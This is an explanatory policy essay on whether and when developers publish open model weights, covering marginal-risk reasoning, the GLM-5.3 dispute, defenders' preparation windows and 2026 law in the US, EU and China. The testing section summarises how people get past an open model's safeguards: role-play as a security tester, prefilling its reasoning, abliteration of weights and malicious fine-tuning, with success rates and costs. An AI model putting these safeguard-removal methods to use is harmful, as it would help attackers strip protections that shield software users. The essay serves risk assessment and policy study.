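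## What follows for decisions to release model weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and the model becomes more useful after release as other people compress it, distill it into smaller models and retrain it. Developers should test what others could turn a model into before publishing it. They often defend publishing weights by the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. This is a fair way to measure a single release, but small increases in risk from many releases can add up to a large one, so developers also need a limit that stays fixed as other models are released. If a rival is about to publish a similar model, withholding the weights mostly delays the risk, which helps only if defenders use the extra time.

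### Testing what others could make of a model

A developer can learn little from a model's refusals about the risk of publishing its weights. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards work well against cleverly worded prompts.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) gives the details. Posing as a security tester on an exercise worked 64 percent of the time, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92 percent of the time. Abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce the internal pattern that accompanies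 a refusal, worked every time. Anthropic's first attempt at abliteration took about 2,200 processor-hours, or only $4,400, and the edited model kept almost all of its abilities. The simulations measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

A developer should therefore test the model after removing its refusals and giving it as much extra training in the dangerous subject as an attacker could afford. OpenAI's "malicious fine-tuning" of gpt-oss is the best-known example. Casper and colleagues list such tests among the field's open technical problems.

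The tests also have to cover abilities that the developer didn't intend to train. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew sharply as a side effect, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Testing compressed copies is easy and clearly worthwhile, since most people at home run a 4-bit version, and knowledge that a developer has removed can return at that precision. Distilled versions take more work. A developer could train a small model on its own large model's answers in a dangerous subject, then test the student. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples for R1's students. If each sample has 5,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter student goes through them twice, the training takes

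6 × 32 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations

That would cost about $5,600 on rented H200 processors at $5.29 an hour each, plus the cost of generating the teacher's samples. A company that can train a frontier-size model can easily afford this.

Such a test would still understate the danger, because later student models will start from better base models. A developer about to release a very large model should assume that a consumer-size model will eventually match it, perhaps 6 to 16 months later if the estimate for GLM-5.3's exploit building is right. The developer could ask whether it would publish the weights if they already ran on a 32 GB laptop. It may still decide to publish, since defences will have improved by the time a laptop can run a model that capable.

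### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed marginal risk as a standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Many warnings about open models at the time described dangers that already existed without them. Under their framework, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
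4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

For instance, a model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if spam filters stop most scams however well they are written. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most did not establish how much risk open models added.

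How much capability a release adds depends on which models it is compared with. A 30-billion-parameter model as good at exploits as GLM-5.3 would add nothing to what people can already download. But it would add a lot to what runs in 32 GB, because people could do privately on a home computer what used to require a server. The first comparison is suited to assessing the risk from a criminal gang that can pay $20 to $40 an hour for a server, and the second to assessing the risk from an amateur with a laptop. When Thinking Machines Lab assessed its Inkling models, it compared them with existing open-weight models and also considered whether they would make harmful abilities easier to use, for example by being more accessible or easier to customize.

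### How small steps add up

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If a rule allows any model that raises the best public score on a dangerous skill by no more than 5 points, ten releases can all pass and together raise that score by 50 points.

Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.3 54.4 percent. Kimi K3 raised the best available score by about 8 points, which its developer could reasonably have called a small step. GLM-5.3 then raised it by about 22 points, a large step that would have been 30 points without Kimi K3.

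The standard also favors developers who publish later. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the first to publish adds a lot of risk and the second adds almost none. One developer that ignores the standard therefore makes it easier for all the others to meet.

Supporters of the marginal-risk framework have good replies. Withholding capabilities that everyone can already download prevents almost no harm, and it deprives honest users of a model. The framework also takes defences into account, so the same model can pose less risk a year later if defences have improved. And no single developer can stop the accumulation by withholding its models if others keep publishing theirs.

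These replies show that marginal risk is the right way to measure the effect of one decision, but not that the total risk is acceptable. To address the total risk, a developer needs a fixed level of ability at which it stops or at least waits, whatever others have published. Thinking Machines Lab partly agrees, calling a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability important but "not sufficient".

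### How four developers decided

OpenAI used both kinds of standard for gpt-oss. Even after malicious fine-tuning, the model stayed below the company's fixed "High" limit and seemed to add little to what other open-weight models could do. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published its weights two weeks later. KrASIA reports that until then, only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive hacking functions. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals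 Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

The delay did little to make the published model safer. Screening and monitoring protect only the copy on Z.ai's own servers, and Blanco reports that other developers published versions without refusals within days. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the weights.

Defenders probably gained more from the delay. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai disclosed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The benefit depends on how many fixes reached users before the weights came out, and two weeks is a short time to get fixes to users.

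Thinking Machines Lab's policy from July 2026 makes the stages more flexible. A model might first be available only through a monitored service, then for customers to fine-tune on the company's servers, and later as a download. At each step the company chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, so a model it holds back today could become safe to publish once defences improve. The company also says the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. Before publishing the Inkling weights, it had four outside organisations test the models for risks that included biological weapons, hacking and harm to vulnerable users. The Inkling models were not at the frontier, so their release was not a hard test of the policy.

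Meta has in effect used model size to decide what to release. It published the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer and kept its much larger teacher, Muse Spark, closed. This withheld much of Spark's general ability but less of its ability in biology, where Glimmer's test scores are closer to Spark's.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic's case against the release is that GLM-5.3 comes close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits but has no safeguards that would hold up against an attacker. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but add that defenders can use it too. On August 17, before the weights were public, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably speed up attacks considerably.

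The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued against such warnings since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he said that opponents of open models were turning many separate unknowns into one broad policy, which could leave defenders less prepared. He went further in early October, writing that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence of harm. He added that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk.

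October brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including serious flaws in GitLab, that some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was now nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period when the software industry has to make very expensive changes to how it works. He also points out that an exploit is only one step of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

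A month without a known disaster is weak evidence that the release was safe, since investigators can rarely trace an attack to a privately run model. The same problem weakens Lambert's observation, which Blanco reports, that closed models account for most of the documented attacks. Black October is also inconclusive, because a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws before attackers do.

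So far, events count more against the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning than against Anthropic's. Anthropic said in April that the fallout from the spread of such models could be severe, which is compatible with many outcomes. Wiblin made the more definite claim that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals would be an actual disaster.

Supporters of open weights also have reasons that don't depend on how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest is to keep a few companies from gaining too much power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Businesses can run open-weight models privately and adapt them, usually for less money. Researchers can study the weights directly, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.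 Open weights also help defenders when closed models refuse to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

Most of the parties have something to gain from their position:

- **Anthropic and OpenAI** sell access to closed models, and free alternatives cost them customers. Lawfare repeats a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.
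- **Nvidia**, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more American open models, sells the chips that people run them on.
- **Z.ai** sells subscriptions to the same models it gives away. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000 percent since January, helped by the attention GLM-5.2 received.
- **Thinking Machines Lab** publishes open-weight models and sells a service for customizing such models.
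- **Lambert** has worked on open models and writes a newsletter about them.

This is a reason to give more weight to evidence from bodies such as AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Their tests support Anthropic's view that open-weight models are only months behind at hacking, but they measure what models can do in a test, not how much harm a release causes.

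### The preparation window

Both sides expect strong hacking models to spread, so what defenders do before then matters a great deal. The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its wide availability without safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so trying to keep it from everyone permanently would either fail or require very intrusive controls. She recommended that governments instead use the buffer to make society more resilient.

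The lag AISI measured suggests that this window lasts roughly 4 to 7 months for hacking. That is shorter than in 2025, so defenders have less time.

For exploit building, the window lasted about 20 weeks, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's delay accounted for two of those weeks. But that window applies to attackers who can rent or buy a server. If a 32 GB computer can first run a comparable model between March 2027 and January 2028, the window for attackers with only a home computer will have lasted 11 to 21 months.

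Anthropic used the time for Project Glasswing, in which defenders it had selected used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That averages about 70 a day over the 20 weeks, and people have to check each one, write a fix and get users to install it. The number of vulnerabilities found therefore overstates how much safer the world's computers have become.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months. Blanco reports that Anthropic later produced an exploit for one publicly known vulnerability at a cost of $20.40. An organisation that takes three months to install updates gets little benefit from a project like Glasswing, and could be worse off.

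OpenAI has adopted the same idea, which it calls the "defender's window". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to require companies that develop, host or use AI models to secure their systems, and to invest in fixing old problems such as insecure software and weak access controls. More than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, so companies on both sides of the dispute over open weights support this approach.

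Lawfare draws a stronger conclusion. It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model at the level of Claude Mythos 5 on their desk, and argues that attempts to keep such models from bad actors cannot succeed and that governments should concentrate on cybersecurity. The forecast is plausible, but if defenders need time to fix software, delaying the models' spread by another few months could still prevent many attacks.

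### What a developer can achieve when others publish

A developer that holds back a model delays attackers only until somebody else publishes one that is about as capable. If d is the length of the delay, the extra time for defenders is

extra time = min(d, t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ is the date on which the developer could have published and t₂ the date on which the next comparable model comes out. Suppose the next one is three months away. A delay of two weeks gives defenders two weeks, but a delay of a year gives them only three months, as does never publishing at all.

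The developer with the strongest open-weight model therefore has the most influence, because the gap between its model and the next best is the largest. Among consumer-size models, the gap is often tiny. Inkling 2 Mini, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B come from three different companies and have the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. If one of those companies had withheld its model, people could have used either of the others for most purposes. The models are less interchangeable for specialised work, since Nanbeige's model solves five times as many command-line tasks as Qwen's.

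| Policy | If every developer follows it | If others publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Publish small models only | Keeps the strongest abilities off private machines until small models catch up | Attackers use another company's large model |
| Delay publication | Gives defenders a period of known length | Gives defenders time until the next comparable release |
| Filter the training data | Makes dangerous knowledge scarce in all open-weight models | Deliberate misusers pick an unfiltered model |
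| Give access to vetted users only | Gives defenders the ability and keeps it from most attackers | Defenders still get a head start |
| Never publish | Keeps every use under the provider's monitoring | Achieves little after the next comparable release |

A rule that allows the release of only models below a certain size is simple, and it works better for hacking than for biology. Very large models are far better than smaller ones at building exploits, so withholding them holds back an important capability. In biology, a size limit would allow the release of the best consumer-size models, which come close to the largest open-weight ones. The limit would also have to tighten as small models improve, or it would eventually allow the release of all the capabilities it was meant to withhold.

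Filtering, by contrast, looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A filtered model doesn't stop a determined person if others publish unfiltered ones. But its developer avoids making things worse, and if the filtered model is the best that fits on a laptop, a would-be attacker has to choose between a weaker model and one that lacks the knowledge.

Vetted access loses the least value when others don't cooperate, because it mainly helps defenders, and that help doesn't depend on keeping attackers out forever. OpenAI chose it for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. The drawback is that the company decides who counts as a defender, and large firms and governments will find it easier to qualify than a volunteer who maintains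 a widely used program.

Never publishing a model's weights has the largest downside, since honest users lose the privacy, control and low prices that open weights offer. It makes sense for a model that would do serious harm and has no close rival. For most other models, giving vetted users access first and publishing the weights after a delay looks better. The delay should depend on how long defenders need to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, and two weeks is probably too short for a model as good at exploits as GLM-5.3.

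### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that stops a developer from publishing weights. Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December 2026.

Federal policy has mostly dealt with closed models. In June President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. A framework that the White House showed to companies on August 4 makes this review voluntary and limits it to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). American open-weight models are exempt for now, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports, though the government might review one later if its abilities jump. The White House has no plans to publish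 the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), so outsiders can't check exactly which models it covers.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A review before release is most useful when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, as with open weights. The government can still ask Anthropic or OpenAI to change a closed model after release.

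On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this with published weights, which the developer cannot control, and argues that export controls work only at the right points in the chain.

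Some American writers want the government to support open weights instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that safer open-weight models should be a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, which would protect developers from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. But in August the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

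The EU's AI Act is stricter about the most capable open-weight models than about the rest. It exempts developers from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, if they publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They still have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

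China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, may be about to regulate AI hacking skills without restricting open weights much. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the rules might change soon. On October 16, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions, and asked for comments by November 15. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The ministries had not issued the final list by October 22, according to *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026).

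The draft contains wide exceptions for openness. It does not cover technology that is already public, such as GLM-5.3's weights. Companies that want to publish new AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). It is less clear what would happen to a general model that is also very good at writing malicious code, because a licence makes sense only for restricted technology, not for technology banned from export.

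Xie and Huang report that a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but that a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices would be exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore offer a compressed model for foreign laptops without that licence.
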